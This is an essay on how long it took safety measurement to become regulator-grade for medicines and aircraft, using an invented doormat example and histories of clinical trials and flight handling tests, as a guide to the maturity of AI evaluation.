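# How long measurement science took to mature for past technologies, and what that suggests for AI evaluation

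## What makes a measurement good enough to regulate with, and how its lag is dated

Metrology is the science of measurement. Metrologists define quantities, develop methods for measuring them and state how uncertain the results are. Everyday devices such as scales, clocks and petrol pumps rely on their work, and so do regulators. An agency that refuses a medicine or grounds a type of aircraft needs a result it can defend to the company that loses money from the decision.

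Medicines, aircraft, software and computer networks were all in wide use before anyone could measure their safety well enough for a regulator to base decisions on the results. Artificial intelligence is now in wide use as well. AI evaluation means testing an AI system to learn what it can do, what it tends to do and how safe it is in use. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, written by Keller, Steed and Bergman for the AI centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone whether the measurement is valid. How long AI evaluation might take to get past that stage looks very different if the older fields took a few years than if they took half a century. Counting those years requires first deciding what makes a measurement good enough and when to start the count.

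### What a regulator needs from a measurement

The example below is an invented product, an electric doormat that melts snow, and all its numbers and dates are made up. Occasionally a doormat gives a visitor a shock, and a government agency wants to keep the dangerous ones off the market.

Before the agency's engineers can measure how dangerous the mat is, they have to choose a quantity to measure, which metrologists call the measurand. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology* says that analysts have to think clearly about what they are going to measure and state it before they give the result. The engineers might choose the current, in milliamperes, that leaks from the heating wire to the wet surface of the mat. But first they need to state what "danger" covers, such as electric shock to a person standing on the mat, but not fire. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science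 Measurement Challenge*, by Wallach, Desai and colleagues, separates this explicit statement from the everyday concept of danger, and places both before the instrument and the individual readings. It argues that AI researchers tend to go straight from the everyday concept to the instrument.

The engineers then have to write down a procedure that strangers can follow. NIST (1994) distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. Repeatability is how closely successive results agree when the same observer follows the same procedure with the same instrument, in the same place and within a short time. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when some of those conditions change. A regulator needs both, because a manufacturer whose mat fails will pay another laboratory to run the test again. In the comparisons that follow, a "repeatable method" is therefore one that independent testers can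 repeat from the written procedure with matching results.

NIST policy treats a measurement result as incomplete until it includes a quantitative statement of its uncertainty. The usual calculation expresses each source of uncertainty as a standard deviation, takes the square root of the sum of their squares, and doubles the answer. Suppose a mat's measured leakage is 0.46 milliamperes and the legal limit is 0.50. If scatter between readings contributes 0.03 and the meter's calibration contributes 0.04, the combined figure is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05, and doubling it gives a result of 0.46 ± 0.10. The true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.36 to 0.56, so this test cannot settle whether the mat meets the limit, but an official who saw only "0.46" would pass it. Keller and colleagues point out that some published AI benchmark results still lack error bars.

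Repeating a test and averaging the readings reduces random error but not systematic error. If a model of meter always reads 0.1 too low, it will be wrong by the same amount in every laboratory that uses it.

Nothing so far shows that leakage current is related to shocks. That is a question of validity, which has two parts. Construct validity is whether a test measures the property it is said to measure. Predictive validity is whether the result predicts what happens in real use.

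Psychologists have long faced the first problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of a questionnaire on English comprehension. A standard way to calibrate one is the Rasch model, in which the chance *p* of a correct answer depends on the person's ability *a* and the question's difficulty *d*: ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*. If the answers fit the model, the questionnaire gives repeatable scores, but it might still be measuring patience with questionnaires instead of comprehension. Psychologists therefore check whether different procedures meant to measure the same attribute give consistent results.

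To check predictive validity for the doormat, the agency would record the leakage of several thousand mats, let people use them, and count the shocks. If leaky mats shock no more visitors than dry ones, the test doesn't predict shocks, however repeatable it is. A test can also predict shocks without measuring their cause. Perhaps cheap mats leak more and also have bad plugs, and the plugs cause the shocks. Leakage then predicts shocks until the agency sets a limit and makers fix the leakage but not the plugs. So a regulator wants both kinds of validity. For AI, Keller and colleagues list as an open question how well tests before release predict what happens after release.

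A regulatory-grade measurement is one that is repeatable, that someone has validated against outcomes in real use, and that a regulator uses to approve or refuse products. Even fields that want to meet this standard move slowly. In chemical safety, the main international rulebook is the OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance of New or Updated Test Methods* (2005), which covers trials across several laboratories, coded samples and independent peer review. The guidance took about nine years to agree. A workshop set out the principles in 1996, a draft circulated in late 2001, a conference in 2002 produced 40 recommendations for changing it, and the final text appeared in August 2005. Validating one test can take "a couple of years or more", according to the OECD, partly because funding is hard to find, and promising methods often stall in the final stages. Experts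 are now revising the guidance after two decades of use. One aim, according to ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*, is clearer criteria for when a method is ready for validation.

### How temperature became measurable

Some physical quantities were once vague, much as "danger" is now. Temperature is the standard example, largely because of the philosopher Hasok Chang's book on its history. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, opens with the astronomer Edmond Halley's complaint in 1693 that workmen marked their thermometers by private standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another".

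Fixed points solved part of the problem. A fixed point is an event that always happens at the same temperature, so makers could mark 0 where ice melts and 100 where water boils, and divide the space between into equal steps. But different liquids follow different patterns of expansion between those two points. When a mercury thermometer marked this way reads 50, one filled with alcohol reads 44 and one filled with water reads 26. To tell which is right, one has to know which liquid expands evenly with temperature, and finding that out requires a thermometer that already works.

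In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to test thermometers without relying on one that was already trusted. He mixed hot and cold water in known proportions and calculated the temperature the mixture should reach. The mercury thermometer came closest. Where the calculation gave 40 degrees, on a scale with boiling at 80, it read 38.6, while the alcohol thermometer read 33.7 and the water thermometer 19.2. But De Luc had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming. John Dalton rejected that assumption in 1808, and checking it would again have required a thermometer everyone trusted.

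Henri Victor Regnault made more progress by testing only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, a property Regnault called comparability, and dropping the question of which thermometer was true. According to the NYU notes, the results, published in 1847, showed that mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made with crystal read 360.5 and one made with ordinary glass read 354. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340.

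Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes comparability as a minimal condition for treating something as a measurable quantity. Two types of thermometer could each meet this condition and still contradict one another. Nobody had final proof that the air thermometer was correct, so someone had to judge that the agreement was good enough to build on. Over a long period, better instruments sharpened the concept of temperature, and with the sharper concept people could build better instruments. Chang calls this epistemic iteration, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the lesson that "what is it?" and "what counts as measuring it?" can only be answered together.

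Safety concepts shift in the same way. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses cars as an example. The industry first blamed accidents on drivers, later took up the "crashworthiness" of the vehicle, and in Europe then widened that idea to cover pedestrians and cyclists. A test validated only for occupant safety provides little evidence of how safe a car is for people outside it.

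A century and a half passed between Halley's complaint and Regnault's tables, even though temperature turned out to be a single thing to measure. AI capability may not be a single thing. *On inventing temperature and the realness of properties*, an essay by a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, imagines one model that is better at Python code and another that is better at translating Latin. Which model is more capable depends on the tasks the tester cares about, and it is hard to see how one number could capture capability.

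### Five milestones and three lags

To compare technologies, one needs the same dates for each. Five will do.

| Milestone | What has to have happened | Electric doormat (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Wide deployment | A large public uses the product as a matter of course | 1930 |
| First binding safety law | A law obliges makers to keep the product safe, whether or not anyone can measure that | 1936 |
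| Repeatable method | Independent testers get matching results from one written procedure | 1945 |
| Validated method | Evidence from real use shows that the results predict harm | 1955 |
| Binding use | A regulator approves or refuses products on the result | 1960 |

The maturation lag runs from wide deployment until the method is repeatable, validated and in binding use. For the doormat, that is 30 years, from 1930 to 1960. It consists of a discovery lag, from wide deployment to the validated method (25 years), and an adoption lag, from the validated method to its binding use (5 years). The two lags have different causes. A long discovery lag suggests that the science was hard or that nobody paid for it. If the adoption lag is the longer one, industry resistance and slow rule-making are more likely causes.

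When a milestone is still in the future, we can know only the minimum lag. In 1950, for example, all anyone could say about the doormat's maturation lag was that it was more than 20 years. Statisticians call this a censored case.

### Where the clock starts

Now suppose that an inventor built the first electric doormat in 1900 and a shop sold the first one in 1912.

| Clock starts at | Maturation lag | Discovery lag | Adoption lag |
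|---|---|---|---|
| Invention, 1900 | 60 years | 55 years | 5 years |
| First sale, 1912 | 48 years | 43 years | 5 years |
| Wide deployment, 1930 | 30 years | 25 years | 5 years |

The product and the test are the same in every row, but changing the starting point halves the maturation lag. The adoption lag stays the same because it doesn't depend on the starting point. This makes it easy to mislead others or oneself. If we count the older technologies from invention but AI from its arrival in ordinary life, AI evaluation will seem to have decades left to mature.

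Medical researchers have made a similar mistake. Research evidence is often said to take 17 years to reach clinical practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found few that were comparable. Three sources had arrived at 17 years, but their agreement was close to a coincidence because they had measured different intervals. One measured from original research to its use in practice, another from drug discovery to commercial sale, and a third traced citations back through successive generations of papers on newborn care. One of the three had also reached its total by adding up separate studies of separate phases. *How long does biomedical research take* adds that the intervals overlapped.

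Wide deployment is the best available starting point for the lag, because that is when the public starts to carry the risk and when outcomes start to become numerous enough to validate a test against. However, the date depends on what counts as "wide". If it means one home in ten, the doormat gets there in 1930, but if it means one home in two, the year might be 1941 and the maturation lag drops to 19 years. This starting point also leaves out earlier work on the test, which engineers may have begun decades before the product sold. A lag dated this way is accurate to within several years at best, and the error could be a decade for a product that spread slowly.

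### The law can arrive before the measurement

Doormats were in wide use in 1930, and a safety law for them followed in 1936. The law required a property that nobody could measure until a test was validated in 1955, 19 years later.

A law like that still lets inspectors visit factories, courts punish makers after an accident, and officials ask experts for an opinion. But the agency cannot test a new mat to find out whether to allow it onto the market. Two people could therefore disagree about whether society had caught up with the doormat by 1940, one because the law existed and the other because the test did not, and both would have their facts right. The lag of law and the lag of measurement are separate quantities, and a short lag in one is not evidence of a short lag in the other.

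A limit can also become binding before it is validated. Suppose the agency had made the leakage limit binding in 1948, seven years before the study that validated it. The adoption lag is then minus seven years. The maturation lag is 25 years, because validation, the last missing piece, still arrives in 1955. (Adding the discovery and adoption lags would give 18, which is how long the public waited for a binding limit, whether or not it was a good one.) From 1948 to 1955 the agency approves and refuses mats based on a figure that might mean nothing. That can still be a reasonable gamble, because compulsory testing produces the records that a validation study needs, and a plausible limit may be better than none. The harm comes if the limit was wrong, because by 1955 every factory has designed its mats around it.

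### Why these cases

The main cases for comparison are medicines, aircraft, software and computer security. People usually choose the first two when they compare AI with older technologies. For example, Weidinger and colleagues draw lessons from pharmaceuticals, aerospace and transport. Software and computer security are more similar to AI, since an AI system is itself software and also faces attackers. All four fields have records good enough to date the milestones.

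The cases are also limited by being famous ones, not a random sample of all technologies that needed a safety test. Historians are much less likely to have written about a product whose test worked from the first year, or one whose makers never found a test and quietly withdrew it, so the selection may bias any average of the lags.

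## Medicines: from labelling rules to the controlled trial

Americans bought medicines in huge quantities long before anyone could show which of them worked. Patent medicines, mostly secret recipes sold under a brand name, made up 28% of the drugs on the US market in 1880 and 72% of drug sales by 1900, according to Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*. Some contained no active ingredient, but their makers advertised them as heavily as the rest. It took most of the twentieth century to reach the current system, in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse a drug based on the result of a controlled trial.

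### Laws about labels, then a law about safety

The first federal law, the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, banned false or misleading labels and required labels to declare any of eleven dangerous ingredients, including alcohol, heroin and cocaine. Nobody had to show the government anything before selling a drug. In 1911, in a case about Dr. Johnson's Cure for Cancer, the Supreme Court held that the ban on false labels covered claims about a drug's contents but not claims about what it cured. Congress extended the ban to such claims in 1912, but officials had to prove that the maker intended to defraud. *Part I* of the FDA's history of its own powers says that the government lost several cases against egregious products as a result.

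One of the cases the FDA lost concerned Banbar, a mixture of milk sugar and horsetail that some diabetics took instead of insulin. The FDA seized it in the mid-1930s. In court, the maker produced letters from grateful customers. Officials matched some of the letters with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The judge accepted that the maker had believed the letters, and Banbar stayed on sale. The letters may well have been sincere, but they were worthless as evidence, because customers wrote when they felt better and those who then died could not correct their accounts.

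In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, one of the new sulfa drugs against bacterial infection. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze. According to the FDA, the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company then shipped it. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that the mixture killed 71 adults and 34 children. The FDA could seize the product only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which implies alcohol, although it contained none. A reform bill had been stuck in Congress since 1933, according to the USP, which publishes US drug standards, but it moved quickly after the deaths.

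The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to send the FDA evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. It required "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" without specifying the methods. If the FDA did not act within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug. William Goodrich, later the FDA's chief counsel, described submissions in which a company doctor had handed out samples and a local physician had written back, "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine."

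### How a controlled trial works

A letter like that cannot separate the drug's effect from what would have happened anyway. This was a particular problem with tuberculosis of the lungs, because patients sometimes recovered on their own. From 1925, doctors treated them for about a decade with a gold compound called sanocrysin. In 1931 a team in Detroit divided 24 patients into two similar groups and flipped a coin to decide which group got the drug. The other group got injections of distilled water, and did better. Yoshioka (1998) describes this trial in *Use of randomisation in the Medical Research Council's clinical trial of streptomycin*, partly to show that the famous British trial of 1948 was less novel than people usually claim.

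The drug in the British trial was streptomycin, an antibiotic isolated in New Jersey in 1943. It stopped tuberculosis in guinea pigs. Britain, short of dollars after the war, bought 50 kilograms, far less than patients were asking for. The Medical Research Council (MRC), which funds medical research in Britain, used most of it for the trial, which it designed with the statistician Austin Bradford Hill.

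The organisers admitted only patients aged 15 to 30 with recent, fast-moving disease in both lungs that surgeons could not treat by collapsing a lung. Fifty-five patients received streptomycin and bed rest, while a **control group** of 52 similar patients received only bed rest, the standard treatment. The MRC used no control group for tuberculous meningitis. Crofton (2004), a doctor who worked on the trial, explains in the memoir *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy* that meningitis had killed almost everyone who caught it, so any recovery was convincing evidence for the drug.

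The trial assigned patients to groups by **random allocation**. Hill drew up a list from random numbers, and staff put each assignment in a numbered, sealed envelope, which they opened only after a panel had accepted the patient. *Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials* distinguishes two effects of this procedure. The random list makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody has thought to measure. The sealed envelopes prevent doctors from learning that the next place is for streptomycin and saving it for a promising patient. The older method of treating every second patient doesn't prevent this, since anyone can work out whose turn is next.

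Streptomycin was being sold on the black market, and the BBC was broadcasting emergency appeals for it. Yoshioka argues that random allocation also had a political appeal for the MRC, partly because it relieved doctors of choosing who would be treated. When a senior physician caught tuberculosis, the council found him streptomycin outside the trial and did not interfere with the random allocation.

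**Blinding** means keeping people from knowing which treatment each patient got. In a double-blind trial, neither the patient nor the researcher knows. The MRC trial was not double-blind, because streptomycin had to be injected and the researchers did not want to give the control patients dummy injections. They did have three specialists grade the chest X-rays without knowing which group each patient was in. Patients did not know they were in a trial, which no ethics committee would accept now.

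A trial also needs an **endpoint**, the outcome used to judge whether the drug worked, and researchers should choose it in advance. Suppose they record twenty unrelated outcomes for a useless drug and call any result significant if chance would produce it one time in twenty. The probability that at least one outcome will look like a success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The practice of planning the analysis in advance came late, even at the FDA. Robert Temple, who joined the agency in 1972, remembered that companies' older submissions often had no written protocol and almost never had a statistical plan.

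After six months, 4 of the 55 streptomycin patients (7%) and 14 of the 52 controls (27%) had died. (Crofton's memoir gives 15 control deaths, but the published statistics fit only 14.) A test of **statistical significance** measures how often chance alone would produce a gap that large if the drug did nothing. Armitage (2009), in *A statistical note on the analysis of the 1948 MRC streptomycin trial*, calculates that the gap was 2.72 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between groups like these. Chance would produce such a gap less than one time in a hundred.

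The same trial also showed the drug's limits. Over the next six months the difference in deaths was smaller, and by the end of the year 12 streptomycin patients and 24 controls had died. The bacteria in many treated patients had become resistant. A doctor who had followed a few patients for three months would have reported a cure. Later trials showed that streptomycin combined with a second drug worked much better than either drug alone.

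### Why rare harms get through

The **power** of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect that is really there, and it depends mainly on the number of patients. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the proportions of patients who have the outcome in the two groups, a standard approximation for the number needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of finding a real difference. With the streptomycin death rates of 0.27 and 0.07, the formula gives 52 patients per group, almost exactly the number the MRC had. Trials of very strong drugs need even fewer. The historian Conrad Keating, in *The Aspirin Foundation Scientific Conference*, recalls that the first test of penicillin against a lethal infection used eight mice, four treated and four untreated.

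Suppose the drug doubles the risk of a rare harm, such as liver failure, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 over the length of a trial. By the same formula, a trial would need about 235,000 patients per group to detect the difference. The large final trials before approval, known as phase III, usually enrol several hundred to several thousand people, according to Junod. They have almost no chance of detecting the doubling.

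A rare harm is only a little easier to detect if it never happens without the drug, so that a single case would raise the alarm. If the drug injures 1 person in 10,000 and 3,000 people take it in trials, the chance of seeing even one case is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or 26%. If five million people then take it after approval, about 500 of them would be injured. Senator Edward Kennedy made this point at a hearing of the U.S. Senate Subcommittee on Health and Scientific Research (1978), saying that a drug is "least safe the day it is approved".

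A controlled trial measures whether a drug works and how often it causes common harms. For rare harms, regulators still have to rely largely on reports from people already taking the drug.

### Thalidomide and the rules that followed

A German company introduced the sedative thalidomide in 1956, and it was soon on sale in more than 40 countries. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, refused to approve it because the application contained too little clinical evidence and almost nothing on long-term toxicity. The American licensee had meanwhile distributed it to nearly 20,000 patients as an experimental drug, often without telling them it was experimental. By late 1961 doctors abroad had linked it to severe birth defects. Thousands of cases occurred worldwide, including 17 known cases in the United States, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*.

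Congress passed the Drug Amendments in October 1962. Companies now had to show that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and the FDA had to approve it explicitly before it went on sale. The effectiveness requirement was a slightly odd response to thalidomide, which did work as a sedative, because a trial of how well people slept would not have revealed the birth defects. The requirement came mostly out of Senator Estes Kefauver's hearings on drug prices. Companies defended their prices by citing the cost of research, and senators then asked to see the research. Louis Lasagna, a clinical pharmacologist, testified that adequately controlled comparisons of drugs were "almost impossible to find".

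The new law required "adequate and well-controlled investigations" but did not define the phrase. The FDA published a definition in September 1969, and the drug makers' trade association sued. In *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association v. Finch*, federal judge Latchum (1970) struck the definition down because the agency had not asked for comments first. The FDA then asked for comments and issued a similar version on 8 May 1970, and the association sued again. Latchum (1970) upheld that version in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson*.

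The 1970 rules had five requirements:

1. The study states its objective clearly.
2. Researchers choose suitable patients, assign them in a way that minimises bias, and make the groups comparable in such things as age, sex and severity of disease.
3. The report explains how they observed and recorded results, and what they did to limit bias in patients and observers.
4. The study compares the drug with a control, so that the effect can be expressed in numbers.
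5. The report summarises how they analysed the data.

Under the 1970 rules, the control group could take a placebo, another drug or nothing. It could also consist of past patients, which meant there was no random allocation, so a study could satisfy the rules and still be weaker in that respect than the 1948 trial. Latchum called the requirements minimal and pointed out that a study could meet all of them and still be invalid. The rules did exclude the letter about eight patients. Carefully conducted and documented uncontrolled studies could support a controlled study but could no longer replace one, and the FDA would not consider isolated case reports at all.

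### Judging the drugs already on sale

Between 1938 and 1962 the FDA had let 9,457 drug applications take effect on evidence of safety alone, and about 4,000 of those drugs were still on the market. The 1962 law applied to them too. The agency hired the National Academy of Sciences to review them, and from 1966 to 1969 thirty panels of six experts evaluated some 16,500 claims on the drugs' labels. The Supreme Court summarized the results in a 1973 opinion (reproduced by FindLaw) and accepted the FDA's approach. The share that failed depends heavily on what one counts.

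| What was counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs the panels rated ineffective outright | About 7% | Latchum |
| Drugs the FDA finally judged ineffective | About one third | FDA |
| Claims without substantial evidence of effectiveness | 70% | FindLaw |
| Drugs effective for every claim on the label | 12% | FDA |

Most drugs fell between the extremes, with ratings such as "probably effective" or "possibly effective". According to the FDA's later account, 40% of claims were rated less than "effective", which is hard to reconcile with the Court's 70%. The panels relied on existing evidence and their own experience rather than running trials, so a poor rating often meant that nobody had done a decent study. The final figure of one third is the best guide to how many drugs failed, because by then companies had had years to produce better evidence.

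Acting on the judgements about the drugs took much longer than reaching them. The FDA had finished 98% of this work by 1984 and removed more than a thousand drugs and combinations from the market. In August 2022 it still listed a few cases as open, and its policy was to let those drugs stay on sale in the meantime.

### Twenty-two years from the trial to the rules

The MRC published its trial in 1948, and the FDA's definition took effect in 1970. For the first 14 of those 22 years, the most obvious obstacle was the law, which let the FDA reject a drug for being unsafe but usually not for being ineffective. For deadly diseases, officials interpreted "unsafe" broadly, arguing that an ineffective cancer drug was unsafe because it kept patients from a treatment that worked. When one company applied to sell Lutrexin for threatened miscarriage and other uses, the FDA told the company that its studies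 were not well enough controlled to support the claims, but still had to let it sell the drug.

Companies had little wish to change this. Kelsey recalled that the fight over new drug laws had gone on for five or six years before thalidomide ended it almost overnight. The historian Tobbell describes how the industry enlisted academic physicians and the American Medical Association against government control in the 1960s. Many doctors did not want officials second-guessing their prescriptions. The association had once tested drugs itself and given the good ones a seal of acceptance, which they needed to be advertised in its journals. It ended the programme in 1955, and after that its advertising revenue rose sharply.

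The other eight years went into working out what the 1962 law meant. Congress gave companies two years to gather evidence on their older drugs. The FDA commissioned its review two years after that, and the panels took three more. The courts added little delay. Latchum's first ruling held up the definition by less than eight months. Two earlier injunctions, which had stopped the FDA from pulling antibiotics off the market, may have helped by pushing the agency to write down its criteria.

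Trained people were scarce throughout. One expert estimated in 1951 that 45% of clinical trials had no control group. Junod writes that even in the early 1960s, researchers at other government agencies knew more about good trials than the FDA did. According to the drug review's final report, which Latchum quotes, evidence was lacking because companies had trouble finding clinical facilities and experienced investigators.

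This shortage is the best argument against blaming the law. If Congress had demanded controlled trials in 1948, hardly anyone could have run them. But companies also had little reason to train or hire investigators while letters from friendly doctors were enough. In the podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* (Sullivan, Carpenter and colleagues), the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that without the FDA's power of veto there would be fewer randomised trials and probably less rigorous evidence. According to the FDA's own history, many companies set up programmes of controlled trials for the first time after 1962. The law probably mattered most, since it accounts directly for 14 years of the delay and also for some of the shortage.

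### The insulin unit, which took three years

Measurement of insulin's strength matured very quickly. Doctors in Toronto first injected a diabetic patient with insulin in January 1922, and by the end of 1923 companies were selling it. They extracted it from animal pancreases, and its strength varied from batch to batch. Too weak a dose left the diabetes untreated, while too strong a dose could cause convulsions or death. Chemists could not yet measure how much insulin an impure extract contained.

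In 1923 a conference convened by the League of Nations' health organisation defined the unit of insulin by its effect on a rabbit. One unit was a third of the amount that lowers the blood sugar of a fasting two-kilogram rabbit from 0.118% to 0.045% within five hours. A test that measures a substance by its effect on a living thing is called a biological assay.

Rabbits also vary in their sensitivity to insulin, so a laboratory with unusually sensitive rabbits would overestimate the strength of every batch. The British pharmacologist Henry Dale therefore arranged for a dry, stable sample of insulin to serve as a common reference, and in 1925 the League's experts redefined the unit as the activity of one eighth of a milligram of that sample. Laboratories could now inject some rabbits with the reference and others from the same stock with the new batch. Sensitive rabbits reacted more strongly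 to both, so the error largely cancelled out. Britain also brought insulin under a licensing law in 1925. In 1941 the US Congress required every batch to be tested, although the University of Toronto, which held the patents, had been checking its licensees' batches since the 1920s.

Insulin was standardised quickly in large part because the question was narrow. The assay had to measure how much of one substance was in a bottle, and a test on a rabbit could do that in hours. Everyone could compare their results with the same reference powder. Manufacturers wanted the unit as much as doctors did, since nobody could prescribe a dose without it. Insulin clearly worked, because patients who had been close to death were recovering and going home, so the unit didn't have to show that. Most drugs have smaller effects on more varied diseases, and there is no reference sample of "effectiveness" for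 laboratories to compare them with.

### A surrogate that misled a mature field

Even after the FDA had good rules for trials, a trial could measure the wrong thing. Waiting for patients to die or have heart attacks takes years, so researchers often use a surrogate, a quantity that is quicker or cheaper to measure than the outcome that matters. The FDA approved the first statin in 1987 because it lowered cholesterol. The amount of HIV in the blood later became another successful surrogate.

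Drugs for heart rhythm turned out less well. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produce extra beats. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats. The FDA approved both in the mid-1980s, and many doctors gave them to heart-attack survivors, expecting to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that expectation. The investigators first tried drugs on each patient and kept only the patients whose extra beats a drug suppressed. They then randomly assigned 755 patients to encainide or flecainide and 743 to matching placebos. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 on placebo (3.5%) had died. The organisers stopped this part of the trial early, in 1989, and published the full figures in 1991.

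Judged by the surrogate measure, the number of extra heartbeats, the drugs had already worked in every patient who took them. But the extra beats were mainly a sign of a damaged heart. Suppressing them did not repair the damage, and the drugs could themselves set off fatal rhythms. The electric doormat had the same problem when its makers fixed the leakage but left the bad plugs. Counting extra beats was repeatable, and any clinic with a heart monitor could do it.

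Doctors could hardly have noticed the harm in their own practices, because they expected some of these patients to die anyway. Detecting it took a control group, with deaths as the endpoint. The FDA continued to accept surrogate endpoints afterwards, and in 1992 it gave itself explicit authority to approve some drugs based on them. It usually asks for further studies after approval to check that patients actually benefit.

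### The dates for medicines

The first safety law dates from 1938, because the 1906 Act covered only labels. A repeatable method dates from the streptomycin trial of 1948, whose published report described the procedure in enough detail for others to follow. A validated method dates from the same trial, because it counted deaths directly instead of using a substitute measure. If validation required proof from ordinary care, the date would be 1964, when Crofton's group in Edinburgh reported curing all its patients with tuberculosis of the lungs, using treatments developed partly through trials. Binding use dates from 1970.

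The start of wide deployment is the hardest date to establish. Patent medicines had been widespread for years by 1906, but most did very little. The powerful modern drugs began with the sulfa drugs, the first of which went on sale in 1935. The table gives both starting points.

| Clock starts at | Wide deployment | First binding safety law | Repeatable method | Validated method | Binding use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
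| Patent medicines | 1906 | 1938 | 1948 | 1948 | 1970 |
| First sulfa drugs | 1935 | 1938 | 1948 | 1948 | 1970 |

The maturation lag is 64 years if counted from 1906, with a discovery lag of 42 years and an adoption lag of 22. If counted from 1935, it is 35 years, with a discovery lag of 13 years and the same adoption lag. Dating validation to 1964 instead of 1948 would move 16 years from the adoption lag to the discovery lag and leave both totals unchanged.

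## Aircraft: handling, metal fatigue and failure probabilities

Aircraft engineers have no single test as general as the controlled trial, which can test almost any medicine. An aircraft may crash because it is hard to control, because a part cracks after thousands of flights, or because several pieces of equipment fail together. Engineers learned to measure these dangers at different times, decades apart.

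The first scheduled airline to carry passengers by aeroplane opened to the public on 1 January 1914. Its flying boat crossed Tampa Bay in Florida with one passenger at a time, and the service lasted about four months. Flying was not in wide use until about 1936, when American airlines carried roughly a million passengers, up from about 6,000 in 1926. The Douglas DC-3 airliner entered service that year.

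The United States passed its first binding air safety law, the Air Commerce Act of 1926, between those dates. It made the Department of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots and certifying aircraft. The department began to issue type certificates, which approve a design so that the maker can sell every aircraft built to it. The first went to a three-seat biplane, the Buhl Airster, in March 1927. Officials could check whether a wing was strong enough, because engineers knew how to calculate the load on it and could pile weights on a real wing until it broke. They relied mostly on opinion to judge whether the aircraft was safe to handle.

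### Handling: what pilots meant by a good aircraft

An aircraft's "flying qualities", or handling, are the features of stability and control that affect how safely and easily a pilot can fly it. Buyers wanted good handling from the start. The US government's specification for the aircraft it hoped to buy from the Wright brothers asked for a machine simple enough "to permit intelligent men to become proficient in its use" within a reasonable time. Harper and Cooper point out in *Handling Qualities and Pilot Evaluation* that such vague wording led to arguments between buyers and sellers for many years.

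Part of the theory was available almost at once. An aircraft is stable if it returns to steady flight by itself after a gust disturbs it. The British mathematician George Bryan worked out the equations for this in 1904, before hearing that the Wrights had flown. From 1912, researchers could measure how stable a design was in a wind tunnel, but they could not use one to find out how stable an aircraft ought to be.

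Experts changed their minds about whether an aircraft should be stable, as the engineer Walter Vincenti recounts in Invention & Technology's *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable?* The more stable an aircraft is, the harder it is to manoeuvre, and several successful aircraft of the First World War were unstable, including the Curtiss Jenny, on which thousands of pilots learned to fly. In 1921 two researchers who had spent two years on flight tests wrote that, generally speaking, "a pilot does not know a stable from an unstable machine". By 1935 hardly any engineer would have defended an unstable design, and as a student in the late 1930s Vincenti learned as fact that a good aircraft is stable.

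Vincenti argues that opinion shifted because the pilot's job had changed. Flights had become longer, and constantly correcting an unstable aircraft was tiring. Pilots now had to take their hands off the controls to work the radio, and they flew through cloud on instruments alone and landed faster. The change in opinion was reasonable, but a stability standard based on the best advice of 1920 would have been out of date within fifteen years. Opinion later changed again for fighters, which designers now make unstable on purpose so that they respond faster, with automatic controls to keep them steady.

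### Sixteen years of false starts

The first attempts to measure handling in flight took place at Langley Field in Virginia, home to the laboratory of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a government research body that later became NASA. *Preliminary Report on Free Flight Tests*, by Warner and Norton, describes flights from the summer of 1919. The next year the NACA put the physicist Frederick Norton in charge of a larger project, which it hoped would produce "definite quantitative standards for controllability".

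Norton's 1921 report contained some useful rules for designers. For example, an aircraft was more stable if its horizontal tail had about 13% of the area of its wings. Norton warned that there was little data and that some results came from a single aircraft. In later flights, pilots moved one control suddenly by a set angle while instruments recorded how quickly the aircraft turned.

Then the work stalled. Norton resigned in 1923 after a long quarrel with a colleague about the design of a wind tunnel, according to *Separating the Real from the Imagined*, a NASA history (Gorn, 2000). The laboratory later collected Navy pilots' handwritten comments on about twenty aircraft. Most of the comments were sketchy, and none included a number. The NACA cancelled the project in 1927.

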